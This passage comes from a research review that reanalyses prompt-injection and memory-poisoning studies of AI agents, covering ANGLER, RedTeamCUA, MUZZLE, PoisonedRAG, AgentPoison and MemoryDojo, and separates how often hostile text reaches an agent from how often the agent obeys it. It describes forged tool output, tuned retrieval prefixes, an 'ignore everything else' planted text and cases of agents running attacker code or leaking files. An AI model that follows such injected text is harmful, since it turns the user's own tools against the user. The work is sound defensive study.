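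A second judge, a language model that read the complete logs, found nearly the same rate of full success, 5.3%. But it found partial compliance in 1,060 runs, compared with 298 under the rules. The additional cases included answers that quoted the attacker's text, calls with incomplete details, and runs in which the agent's plan changed without meeting the final criterion. Some of these are early signs of a changed decision, but others, such as a quotation in an otherwise ordinary answer, may be harmless. The rules could also overcount successes. They gave attacks with disguised wording a success rate of 13.6%, compared with about 9% from the language model.

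The choice of goals affected the result much more than the choice of judge. Three of the 35 goals only required the agent to output a particular string, and the language-model judge counted 35.7% of those runs as full successes. For the 32 goals that required a sensitive tool call, the rate was 2.5%. The three string-output goals made up less than a tenth of the runs but more than half of the full successes. The 2.5% rate is the relevant one for risks such as stolen files or unauthorized payments, and Ying and colleagues rightly advise reporting the two rates separately.

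Web agents often have to take several steps to complete an attack, so researchers can measure an intermediate step as well as the outcome. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted attacks on nine simulated websites and ran each of eight models 900 times. ANGLER revises its attacks based on earlier runs, whereas WASP and several other web benchmarks use fixed attacks. Its attacks on web pages include a button or link, and the log records whether the agent activates it. Code then checks whether the website is in the state the attacker wanted when the run ends. If the agent makes an unwanted change but reverses it before then, the attack counts as a failure.

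| Model | Activated the planted button or link | Completed attack: pop-up | Completed attack: ordinary page text | Completed attack: text added to the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 42.3% | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 39.8% |

(Huang and colleagues also give the last figure as 32.9%.)

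Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked in 75.8% of pop-up attacks but completed the attacker's task in 14.0%. The completion rate alone doesn't show how often it left the user's task for a page the attacker controlled, while the click rate alone would make it look nearly as vulnerable as GPT-4o. The newer models seldom clicked. Some attacks succeed without a click, so dividing completions by clicks does not give an accurate success rate for the second step. Sonnet 5.5, for example, completed 2.2% of the attacks in ordinary page text and clicked in none of them.

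ANGLER's headline success rate, 20.36% across all models, includes attacks that add text to the user's own request. These account for nearly all the successes against the two newest models. An agent has little reason to distrust text in its user's request, so for those models the rate mostly measures obedience to the user. Tests called "direct" injection also differ considerably, since GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed OpenAI's version.

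Revising the attacks raised the average success rate from 15.24% to 20.36%. The evidence for which part of the method helped is weak. Against one model, Qwen3-VL, the full method first scored 14.6%, then 12.1% and 11.0% when Huang and colleagues repeated it twice. Versions with one part removed scored between 10.3% and 12.0%, about the same as the repeats. The attacks also cut the share of user tasks that agents completed from 61.9% to 44.4%, an effect that attack success rates don't measure.

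### False data with no instruction

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker tries to get the agent to follow an instruction. An attacker can instead leave the user's instruction alone and falsify the information the agent uses to carry it out. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies one form of this, in which the attacker disguises untrusted text as data from a trusted source.

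A tool result usually mixes data of both kinds. When an agent reads an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. If the body imitates the layout of the mail tool's output, the model may interpret part of it as a separate email from the user's colleague Alice. It then continues with the user's task but treats the attacker's words as Alice's.

Choi and colleagues express the difference in terms of the model's output. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. An instruction injection succeeds when

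LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

so that the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions. A data injection succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

and the model behaves as if a trusted source had supplied the text. The imitation doesn't have to be exact. A database accepts only valid syntax, but a model infers where one record ends and another begins, and it can be wrong even when the surrounding software has correctly marked the text as part of the email body.

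Across six models, these attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with data in JSON, a common structured format, and in 33.3% to 100% with web page structure. Against the leading agent defenses, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, while data injection succeeded in at most 50.0%. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the format the agent uses.

They also demonstrated the attack on products. A GitHub comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer led Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run the attacker's commands. In another attack, a forged tool result got a coding agent to merge a contribution without reviewing its code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

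These results show a gap in the older benchmarks, because a model could learn to ignore every order in an email, hold the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks close to zero, and still misjudge who sent the email. Choi and colleagues have therefore extended AgentDojo with data attacks. They propose keeping trusted and untrusted data apart, which would help with forged senders but not with the false account number on the electricity bill, because the agent has to use the number supplied by whoever wrote the bill.

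### Position and channel

Agents may also respond differently depending on when and where they encounter an attack. Rashidi tested timing by putting the same kind of attack in the result of one of the first five tools in a sequence. The experiment used 20 tasks and GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. The attack's success rate was 60% at the first position, then 20%, 10%, 0% and 0% at the next four. This looks like strong evidence that agents resist attacks better once a task is under way.

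Most of the fall has a different cause. Agents often finished the task before they called the tool with the attack in its result.

| Position of the attack | Runs that ended before the attack | Runs that reached it without complying | Runs that complied | Complied, among runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
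| 5 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

None of the tasks needed more than three tools, so an agent could encounter an attack at the fourth or fifth position only by making unnecessary calls. The values in the last column still fall, but they are based on seven runs at each of the second and third positions and five at the fourth and fifth combined. These counts are approximate because Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of tool calls and did not check that the model had received the text.

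Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result because two-thirds of the successful attacks occurred there. That would be poor protection. The experiment used short tasks and placed the same number of attacks at each position, but a real attacker can choose a source that the agent is likely to consult later, and coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never complied in the same tests, but with the attack at the first position it called no tool in nine of the 20 runs. In one of these, it answered a question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar. The attack could therefore have reached the model in only 11 runs, and its failure in all 11 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly one in four.

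The DeepSeek Harness assessment is more useful for comparing channels because it used the same goals and wordings in every kind of content. Each figure below is the share of full successes in 455 runs, according to the rule-based judge.

| Content carrying the attack | Delivered as text | Delivered as a file |
|---|---|---|
| Skill file | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
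| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Email headers | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0.0% | 25.5% |

A skill is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job. The high rate for skills is unsurprising, since an agent loads a skill in order to follow its instructions. The rates for web pages, documents and email headers differ so little that chance could explain much of the difference.

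The 0% result for hidden characters in text form is poor evidence that the model resisted, because the test may not have delivered the attack. Ying and colleagues note that replacing a real file with plain text can remove the processing that determines whether hostile text reaches the model. Testing only the text form would also have missed the most successful combination in the study.

The table also can't show which channel poses the greatest risk to a user, because the experimenters decided how often the agent encountered each one. Attacks in skills succeeded about three times as often per exposure as attacks in web pages. But if an agent opened a hundred unfamiliar pages for every unfamiliar skill it loaded, and the same small share of each were hostile, web pages would cause about thirty times as many successful attacks as skills. If attackers found it easier to get people to install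 a hostile skill than to steer an agent to a hostile page, skills could cause more. Measuring the overall risk requires tests in which the attack has to reach the agent without the experimenters' help.

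## Experiments in which the attack must reach the model unaided

In an end-to-end test, experimenters leave the hostile text somewhere an attacker could have put it, give the agent an ordinary task and observe what it does. The agent may never come across the text, because a search ranks other documents above it or because the agent doesn't reach the page that contains it. Such tests are rarer than forced-exposure tests, and most use small samples.

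### How a search decides what the agent reads

Many agents search documents by means of embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, in such a way that texts about the same thing get similar vectors. The system stores one vector for each document. When a question arrives, the system converts it as well and compares it with every document, usually by cosine similarity:

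sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The system then gives the model the *K* documents with the highest scores.

A planted document gets into the context if fewer than *K* genuine documents score higher. For example, if *K* is 5 and the fifth-best genuine email scores 0.75, a planted email gets in with a score of 0.76 but not 0.74. The attacker usually can't see the collection, so they don't know what score is needed.

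The number of documents in the collection matters less than the number that answer the question well. If only two emails in a large mailbox deal with the user's question, the other three retrieved emails will be weak matches, which a planted email can outscore more easily. But an instruction to send a spreadsheet to a stranger is unrelated to the user's question, so on its own it will usually score lower than even the weak matches.

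### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early attack that had to reach the model unaided. It targeted retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions from documents that a search has returned. The attacker planted five texts for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time.

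Allowing five planted texts per question favors the attacker, because if the search returns five documents, all of them can be planted. Chang and colleagues report that the same method succeeded in 58% of cases with one planted document and the model Llama 2 7B. The attack also changed only the system's answers, since the system had no tools to misuse.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to agents with AgentPoison. Some agents keep records of past tasks and look up similar ones as examples before they act. The attacker adds a few false records that pair a trigger phrase with a harmful action, such as making a self-driving car stop suddenly. If a later request contains the trigger, the search should return the false records and the agent should copy the action. The experiments covered agents for driving, question answering and health records, each with two to twenty false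 records.

AgentPoison reported the stages separately, which was unusual at the time. On average, retrieval succeeded in 81.2% of cases, the agent chose the target action in 59.4% of the cases where retrieval had succeeded, and the attack had its final effect in 62.6% of all cases.

These figures are inconsistent with a single chain of steps. If the effect required both successful retrieval and the target action, it could occur in at most about 0.812 × 0.594 = 48% of cases. The mismatch arises partly because retrieval counted as successful only if every returned record was false, so an attack could fail that test and still work through a mixture of false and genuine records.

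The larger problem may be that the end-to-end rate counts harm the attack did not cause. Chen and colleagues ran an older attack, BadChain, against one version of the question-answering agent. Retrieval succeeded in 1.2% of cases and the agent never chose the target action after a successful retrieval, yet the end-to-end rate was 45.1%. That agent answered only 51% of questions correctly without an attack. The results include no end-to-end rate for unattacked runs, so nobody can tell how much of the 62.6% would have happened anyway.

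The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the end-to-end rate. Even the retrieval rate assumes that the user's request contains the trigger. An outsider would have to get the trigger into that request, and the experiments did not measure how often anyone could.

### One planted document among millions

Chang and colleagues removed the trigger from the user's request. They used eleven collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search, with up to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they planted a single text and checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. The text contained an instruction to ignore everything else and answer "Yes".

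On its own, the planted text was never retrieved from any collection. Repeating the user's question at the start of the text helped in some collections but much less in others. In ArguAna, for example, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, it got the text into the top five results only about 20% of the time. The researchers then used an automated search, which needed only ordinary access to the embedding model, to find a short prefix that brought the text closer to the question.

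With a prefix of ten tokens, the search returned the planted text for 94.1% of questions on average. The rate was at least 97% in eight collections, 87.6% in TREC-COVID, 77.5% in ArguAna and 74.0% in MS MARCO. The abstract's description of near-100% retrieval across all eleven collections is too strong for the last three. Longer prefixes, however, typically raised the rates for ArguAna and MS MARCO above 80%.

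The attack's success depended on competition from genuine documents rather than on the size of the collection. FEVER has 5.4 million documents and still returned the planted text almost every time. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack always worked, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of about 0.64. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A collection therefore gives some incidental protection on the topics it covers well.

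The comparison of embedding models rests on less evidence. Chang and colleagues tested eight models, but only on a single collection of financial questions. When the attacker tuned the prefix to the model the system used, the retrieval rate was 90% for OpenAI's model and 100% for the other seven. Every figure in this comparison is a multiple of ten, which suggests a sample of about ten questions.

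The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker guessed the wrong model. In searches that used OpenAI's model, prefixes tuned to any of the other seven models got the text into the top five results at most 30% of the time. Prefixes tuned to OpenAI's model worked better on other models, with an average of 74% across all eight. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could plant several versions of the text, but these experiments allowed only one planted item.

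The attacker also has to anticipate the question. Slight rewording makes little difference, since paraphrasing the questions lowered retrieval by less than ten percentage points in most collections. But a text tuned to questions about travel expenses is unlikely to be retrieved when the user asks about something else. If the user asks the targeted question in one task out of fifty, the text reaches the model in only about 2% of tasks, even with perfect retrieval. The retrieval rates don't account for how often users ask the targeted question, which will vary enormously from one question to another.

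Retrieving the planted text did not guarantee that the model followed it, either. In a further test, the researchers passed the search results to about a dozen open models and made a proper counterfactual comparison, counting the questions that got the answer "Yes" with the planted text in the collection but not without it. The share of such questions was close to 100% for many combinations of model and collection, but for one model it ranged from 10% to 70%. These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that a retrieved text can reliably hijack nearly any model.

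### Searching a mailbox

In the most informative part of the study, Chang and colleagues had agents search the mailbox of one employee from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt energy company's email. A language model wrote ten questions that the employee might often ask, and the researchers planted one hostile email for each. One system was a single agent with tools for searching the mailbox, sending email, listing contacts and running Python code. A second system divided this work among several agents.

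The researchers tested each attack in four forms. In the first, they assumed that the email was already in the context, as a forced-exposure test does. In the other three, the email began with the user's question, a tuned prefix, or both, and the search had to find it. The figures below are average success rates over five repeats of the ten questions.

| Model and attack | Exposure assumed | Question added | Prefix added | Both added |
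|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: sends a phishing link | 87% | 51% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini: copies the attack into outgoing email | 83% | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini: sends a phishing link to all contacts | 44% | 63% | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini: runs the attacker's code | 4% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several agents: runs the attacker's code | 54% | 56% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4o: sends a phishing link | 77% | 38% | 66% | 84% |
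| GPT-4o: copies the attack into outgoing email | 1% | 8% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o: sends a phishing link to all contacts | 100% | 99% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o: runs the attacker's code | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, several agents: runs the attacker's code | 58% | 56% | 72% | 80% |

The version with both additions did better than the assumed-exposure version in five of the ten rows and worse in four. The rates with assumed exposure were therefore not upper limits, as they would have been if failure to reach the context were the only difference between the two kinds of test.

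Poor retrieval can't explain the cases where the attack did worse when the agent had to find the email. The search returned the emails in the last two columns 98% to 100% of the time, even though the agents often rewrote the user's question before searching. GPT-4o-mini copied the attack into its outgoing email in 83% of runs where exposure was assumed, but in at most 64% where it had to find the email, although it found the tuned versions every time.

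The additions must therefore have changed how the model responded. Chang and colleagues suggest the combined version worked better because it resembled the question more closely, but the experiment did not test this directly.

Two attacks can have the same overall success rate but different results at each stage. GPT-4o-mini copied the attack in 46% of runs both when the email began with the question and when it began with a tuned prefix. The search returned the first version 63% of the time, so the model must have copied it in about 73% of the runs in which it saw it. The search returned the second version every time, so it gave no protection, and the model copied the attack in 46% of those runs. A better search filter or a more resistant model could help a defender stop the first version.

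A forced-exposure rate can overestimate overall risk when the text would seldom have reached the context, or when the words that get it there weaken it. It can underestimate the risk when those words make the text more persuasive. In the code-running attack on GPT-4o-mini, the rise from 4% to as much as 26% was much larger than the variation between repeats, so a developer who relied on the forced-exposure figure would have underestimated that risk about sixfold.

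With GPT-4o, the multi-agent system ran the attacker's code in 58% of runs when exposure was assumed and in 80% with both additions. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 54% to 36%, but the repeats varied so much that the fall could be chance. Most of the gap between one agent and several was already present when exposure was assumed (with GPT-4o, 2% for one agent and 58% for several), so retrieval did not create it.

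These results show that an ordinary search can retrieve a malicious email and that the email can change what an agent does. They are a poor guide to success rates in current products, because they cover only ten questions about one mailbox and both models date from 2024. The search also used embeddings alone, while many real systems add keyword matching (hybrid search) or a reranker, a second model that reads the candidates alongside the question and reorders them. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither. A prefix tuned to one embedding model might fail against a reranker, or an attacker might learn to tune it for both.

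### Getting a tool chosen

Some attacks must win a similar competition before the agent sees any tool output. An agent with a large library of tools can't always fit every tool's description into its prompt, so it may first search the library for descriptions that suit the task and then let the model choose from the shortlist.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) presents an attack on this process called ToolHijacker. The attacker adds a tool document, containing a name and a description, to the library. The document must score well enough in the search to make the shortlist, and the description must then lead the model to choose the attacker's tool over the genuine ones. The method optimizes the text for each step separately, because wording that scores well in the search may not affect the model's choice.

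If the real attack is in the tool's output, both steps belong to its reach:

P(output reaches the context) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen | shortlisted)

Suppose a malicious tool makes the shortlist for 60% of relevant tasks, and the model chooses it in half of those cases. Its output enters the context in 30% of relevant tasks. InjecAgent and similar tests treat this figure as 100%.

When the model chooses the attacker's tool, the attack has also changed a decision. The model has already read the attacker's description, and its call may pass the user's data to the tool. This can do harm even if the tool returns nothing hostile, and a test that starts with the tool's output would miss it. Codex, by contrast, has no shortlist, so the attacker's main obstacle there is getting the user to install the tool.

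### Finding the way to a hostile page

Agents that browse the web or operate a computer reach most material by moving from page to page. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. It compared tests that start at the hostile page with tests in which the agent has to navigate there.

The researchers connected a virtual Linux computer to copies of a discussion forum, a workplace chat service and a file-sharing site. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to install software by following instructions on one of these sites. The attacker can write only where ordinary users can, such as in a forum comment, and tries to get the agent to delete the user's files, stop a service or send data out. The full benchmark combines nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals in four variations, for 864 cases.

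In most of the experiments, a script took the agent straight to the hostile page. The researchers added the script because GPT-4o often failed to find the page in early trials, which left them unable to observe how it would behave there. With the script, the share of cases in which the attack succeeded at least once in three runs was 66.2% for GPT-4o, 42.9% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% for OpenAI's Operator.

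A second measure used a language model to read the logs and count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases. The gap between attempts and successes was largest for data theft through the forum, which GPT-4o attempted in 88% of cases and never completed. Stealing data took several steps, whereas deleting a file took one command. GPT-4o failed at the theft for lack of skill, and a more capable agent that attempted it as often would have leaked the files.

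The success rate also depended on the user's request. Attacks on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent succeeded in 47.5% of cases when the request was vague and in 38.5% when the user gave detailed instructions. No attack succeeded when the user asked the agent only to find the relevant information and planned to carry out the steps personally. The agent then had no reason to run commands, so a command in a forum comment had much less to do with its task.

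For the comparison with end-to-end tests, Liao and colleagues chose 50 cases with especially high success rates.

| Agent | Started at the hostile page | Had to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with every request for approval granted | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

The researchers attribute the gap largely to agents' limited abilities, such as failing to find the page, but these navigation failures explain only part of it. They read the end-to-end runs by hand and recorded why each attack failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find the page in 15 of 50 tasks, which accounts for most of the 25 failed attacks against it. The Operator variant failed to find it in 11 tasks, but in another 16 it ignored the hostile text and carried on with its work.

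Some of the gap probably comes from the design. In the tests that started at the page, an attack counted as successful if any of three runs succeeded, while the end-to-end breakdown gives one outcome per task. The step limits also differed, at ten and fifty. Because the researchers picked the 50 cases for their high success rates, some of those rates were probably high by chance and would have fallen in any new test.

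The hand-sorted outcomes are more useful than the comparison because they give all three factors of the risk equation for the same attacks on the same agent. The percentages below are calculated from the counts.

| Agent | Reached the hostile text | Followed it, if reached | Completed the attack, if followed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, every request granted | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
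| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

(The rates for Opus 4.5 cover 46 tasks. The table omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an overall rate of 60%, because ten of its runs stopped suddenly and the recorded outcomes add up to only 47 of 50.)

Opus 4.5 was about as likely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet to follow the hostile text after seeing it. Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded much more often overall, because it rarely got lost and almost always finished what it started. The older agent was safer only because it was less capable of completing its tasks.

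Opus 4.6 has the same overall rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a different reason. It reached the text every time and completed every attack it began, but in half the tasks it identified the text as an attack and refused. Greater general ability would have made the attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet more successful. Opus 4.6 could not improve at reaching the text or completing attacks, so its overall rate depended only on whether it decided to follow the text.

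Operator's normal configuration adds two checks, one that looks for prompt injection and one that asks the user to approve important actions. The researchers assumed that an attentive user would stop the attack whenever either check fired. The injection check fired in 30 of the 50 tasks and the approval check in three. Five attacks succeeded, a rate of 10% that depends on the user paying attention every time.

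### Newer models on the same benchmark

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested three models released between February and May 2026 on 50 forum cases from the same benchmark. They compared the benchmark's fixed attack text with an automated attacker that analyzed its failed attempts and made up to ten attempts per case. An attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task, which it usually did.

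| Model | Fixed text | Up to ten adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 28% |

The ranking from the fixed text is misleading. The adaptive attacker succeeded slightly more often against Gemini 3.5 Flash than against Opus 4.8, even though Gemini had looked the safest of the three models. Fifty cases are also too few to rule out a low success rate, because an attack that works 2% of the time would fail in all 50 more than a third of the time.

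The 16% for Opus 4.6 is less than a third of the 50% that Liao and colleagues found with the same style of attack. The most obvious reason is how the cases were chosen. Xiong and colleagues drew theirs at random from the forum tasks, while Liao and colleagues used the 50 cases where attacks had worked best. Both figures are valid for the cases tested, but neither measures the model's vulnerability on RedTeamCUA as a whole.

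It is harder to say how much of the increase came from better attacks. A version of the attacker that had ten attempts but did not learn from failure succeeded in 34% of cases against Opus 4.6. Xiong and colleagues credit the rise from 16% to better-composed text rather than the extra attempts, arguing that repeating a fixed text would reproduce the same attack. But the agent might respond differently to the same text. The original benchmark ran each attack on the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent three times, and 42.9% of attacks succeeded at least once, while only 21.6% succeeded all three times. The further rise from 34% to 54% is better evidence for learning, because both versions of the attacker had ten attempts.

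These figures are stronger evidence about the second stage, changing the decision, than about the first, reaching the context. The threat model assumes that the agent will read the planted comment during its task, and there is no separate rate for how often it does.

### Attackers who study where the agent looks

An attacker has to choose where on a busy website to leave the malicious text. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice for attacks on agents that operate a browser. The system first runs a copy of the agent on the user's task and records which parts of each page the agent reads. It then plants an attack in one of those places and runs the task again.

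When an attack fails, the system checks whether the text ever appeared in the agent's context. It puts the text in another place if it never appeared, and changes the wording if it appeared but the agent ignored it. An attacker who knew only that the attack had failed might waste many attempts rewording text that had never reached the agent.

On a simulated forum, new posts were nearly useless for attacks because other posts quickly buried them and the agent never saw them. Replies to existing posts worked best. On a site for managing software projects, attacks worked best in comments on existing issues, which anyone with an ordinary account could write.

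A small experiment tested placement and wording separately. Each attack tried to get the agent to add a stranger to a software project, and each combination had five runs with no later revision. Attacks placed at random never worked. Attacks placed in an issue title also failed, because the text exceeded the length limit. When the system chose the place but used plain or standard wording, the agent never complied. When the system chose both the place and the wording, the agent adopted the goal in three runs and achieved it in two. Five runs per combination is a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if an attack has to succeed at both stages.

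The main experiment consisted of five complete searches for an attack on an agent using GPT-4o for each of eleven attacker goals. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 searches and achieved it in 18. The goals included deleting accounts and sending passwords to a fake login page. The agent never managed to create a webhook that would have forwarded project activity to the attacker, a task that required filling in a long form.

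Models can also rank differently on the two measures. On the forum tasks, GPT-4o adopted the attacker's goal in 12 of 15 searches and achieved it in seven. In the other five, it often returned to the user's task partway through. GPT-4.1 adopted the goal in ten searches and achieved it every time. It would look slightly safer than GPT-4o in a test that stopped at the first sign of compliance, although its users would have suffered more harm.

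Syros and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already worked, ten times on each of three sites, and 86.7% of the replays succeeded. This rate measures how reliably an attack works once the attacker has found it, whereas the 18 successes in 55 searches measure how often the system found an attack that worked from beginning to end. Both results apply to agents without dedicated defenses against prompt injection, running on models that are now old. An attacker would also need a working copy of the agent to study beforehand.

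## Experiments that follow an attack through memory and between agents

An agent with long-term memory can carry an attack from one conversation into the next. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user likes outgoing invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

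Such an attack has to get through both stages twice, first in the conversation that stores the false preference and again in a later one that retrieves it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that success at isolated steps does not imply that the whole attack works.

On the second pass, the agent sees an entry in its own records rather than an email from a stranger. The entry is often phrased as a fact about the user, and usually nothing in it shows where it came from.

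If the agent acts on a stored note, the memory system may record what the agent did, and that record then contains the attacker's idea too. Yang and colleagues call this propagation, and use persistence for the case where the original entry stays in memory. Once an attack has propagated, deleting the original entry does not end it. Their benchmark plants one hostile text in one tool result, gives the agent a series of ordinary tasks, and checks each later task for the behavior the attacker wanted. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, and tailoring the text to each system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

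Experiments with long series of tasks need two success rates, one for agents and one for tasks. Suppose an attack runs against ten agents, each of which then does ten more tasks, and five of the agents misbehave on one task each. The attack affected 50% of the agents but only 5% of the tasks. MemoryDojo reports both rates.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps separately in six models. In the test of writing to memory, a user asks about a document, such as a news article, a patent or a piece of code, to which the attacker has added text. The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change how an agent used its tools. An attempt counted as a success only if the system stored a note with the meaning the attacker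 intended.

The later tests took place in new conversations without the document. To test retrieval, the researchers had a small model pick out the stored notes that seemed relevant to the user's new request. To test use, they put the false note in the context and had another model judge whether the assistant's answers or actions reflected it. The agent tasks ran in a simulated environment built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Half of the new requests were related to the false note.

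The table covers the 200 notes aimed at agents' actions. The last two columns are for related requests.

| Model | Note written | Note retrieved, if written | Note used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

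Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks safer than the other models in this table only because it seldom wrote the note, as the first column shows. (Its 6.5% is 13 of 200 notes, although Pulipaka and colleagues also give the number as 15.) When they supplied the note themselves, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The rates for retrieval and use suggest that the attack would have worked in about 56% of related tasks if another component had written the notes, such as an import feature or a model that shares the same memory and writes such notes more often.

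Sonnet also behaved differently from the other models when it stored nothing. In 61% of those runs it refused openly, often telling the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow. GPT-5.4 refused openly in 3% of such runs and otherwise just answered the question. Both responses keep the memory clean, but the user learns that the document is hostile only if the model refuses openly.

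Sonnet was less resistant to false memories about the user's preferences, beliefs and personal details. It stored 64.2% of them, and these influenced 69% of its related conversations. This is understandable, since a note that the user likes a certain brand looks like something an assistant should remember, unlike a note about uploading the user's files to an unfamiliar address.

The software around a model also affects what it stores. Pulipaka and colleagues rebuilt each vendor's system prompt and memory tools from publicly circulated copies, then swapped them between models. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false preference in the setup modeled on OpenAI's product and fewer in those modeled on Anthropic's and Google's. Sonnet resisted the notes aimed at agents comparatively well even in more permissive setups, which suggests that some of its resistance comes from training.

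Relevance had the largest effect on the later stages. For unrelated requests, the small model retrieved the agent notes only 13% to 18% of the time, and agents used them in only 6% to 17% of cases even when the notes were in the context. Agents used the notes in 45.5% of all 1,200 agent tasks, related and unrelated. The 60% to 89% range in the paper's abstract covers related tasks only. All these rates count actions the agent only attempted, so they measure changed decisions rather than effects.

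### Multiplying the stages

The product of the three rates is about 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60) and about 79% for GPT-5.4 (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83).

An appendix to the paper follows the same notes through all three steps, so the combined rate can be compared with the product. For Sonnet, the combined rate was 3.0%, close to the product. This agreement is weak evidence, because Sonnet wrote only three of the 100 notes, and the system retrieved all three and the agent used them. For GPT-5.4, the combined rate was 63.0%, well below 79%.

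Most of the gap for GPT-5.4 comes from the writing step. The appendix gives a writing rate of 81% rather than 97%, which lowers the product to 66%. Sampling can't explain the lower rate, because the related and unrelated halves together make up the same 200 notes, and GPT-5.4 wrote only 79% in the other half. The appendix scores one fixed version of the attack, which may not be the version behind the main results. So the check gives no strong reason to think the steps depend on each other in this case, but it does show that the product is less reliable when its rates come from different attacks.

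The models also rank differently on the combined rates than on writing alone. For false preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.4 wrote more of the notes than Sonnet (94% against 72%) but used far fewer of those it retrieved (46% against 83%). The whole attack succeeded in 41% of related conversations with GPT-5.4 and 52% with Sonnet.

One set of estimates in the appendix uses a rate measured in the wrong setting. Some memory systems retrieve notes by comparing embeddings, and in the tests this kind of search returned the planted agent notes nearly every time, even for unrelated requests. To estimate the combined rate for such systems, Pulipaka and colleagues multiplied this retrieval rate by the rate of use they had measured when the small model chose the notes. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and unrelated requests, this gave 27.5%. But the small model had retrieved only about a dozen notes, which it had classified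 as relevant, and agents are more likely to act on relevant notes. When the researchers put all the stored notes in the context, so that retrieval was certain, the combined rate was 7%.

### The same attacks in the vendors' own products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand in the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 with extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the target memory in 24 of 25 cases. Sonnet's one failure involved a false preference or belief, so it stored every agent note in the sample, compared with 6.5% in the test harness.

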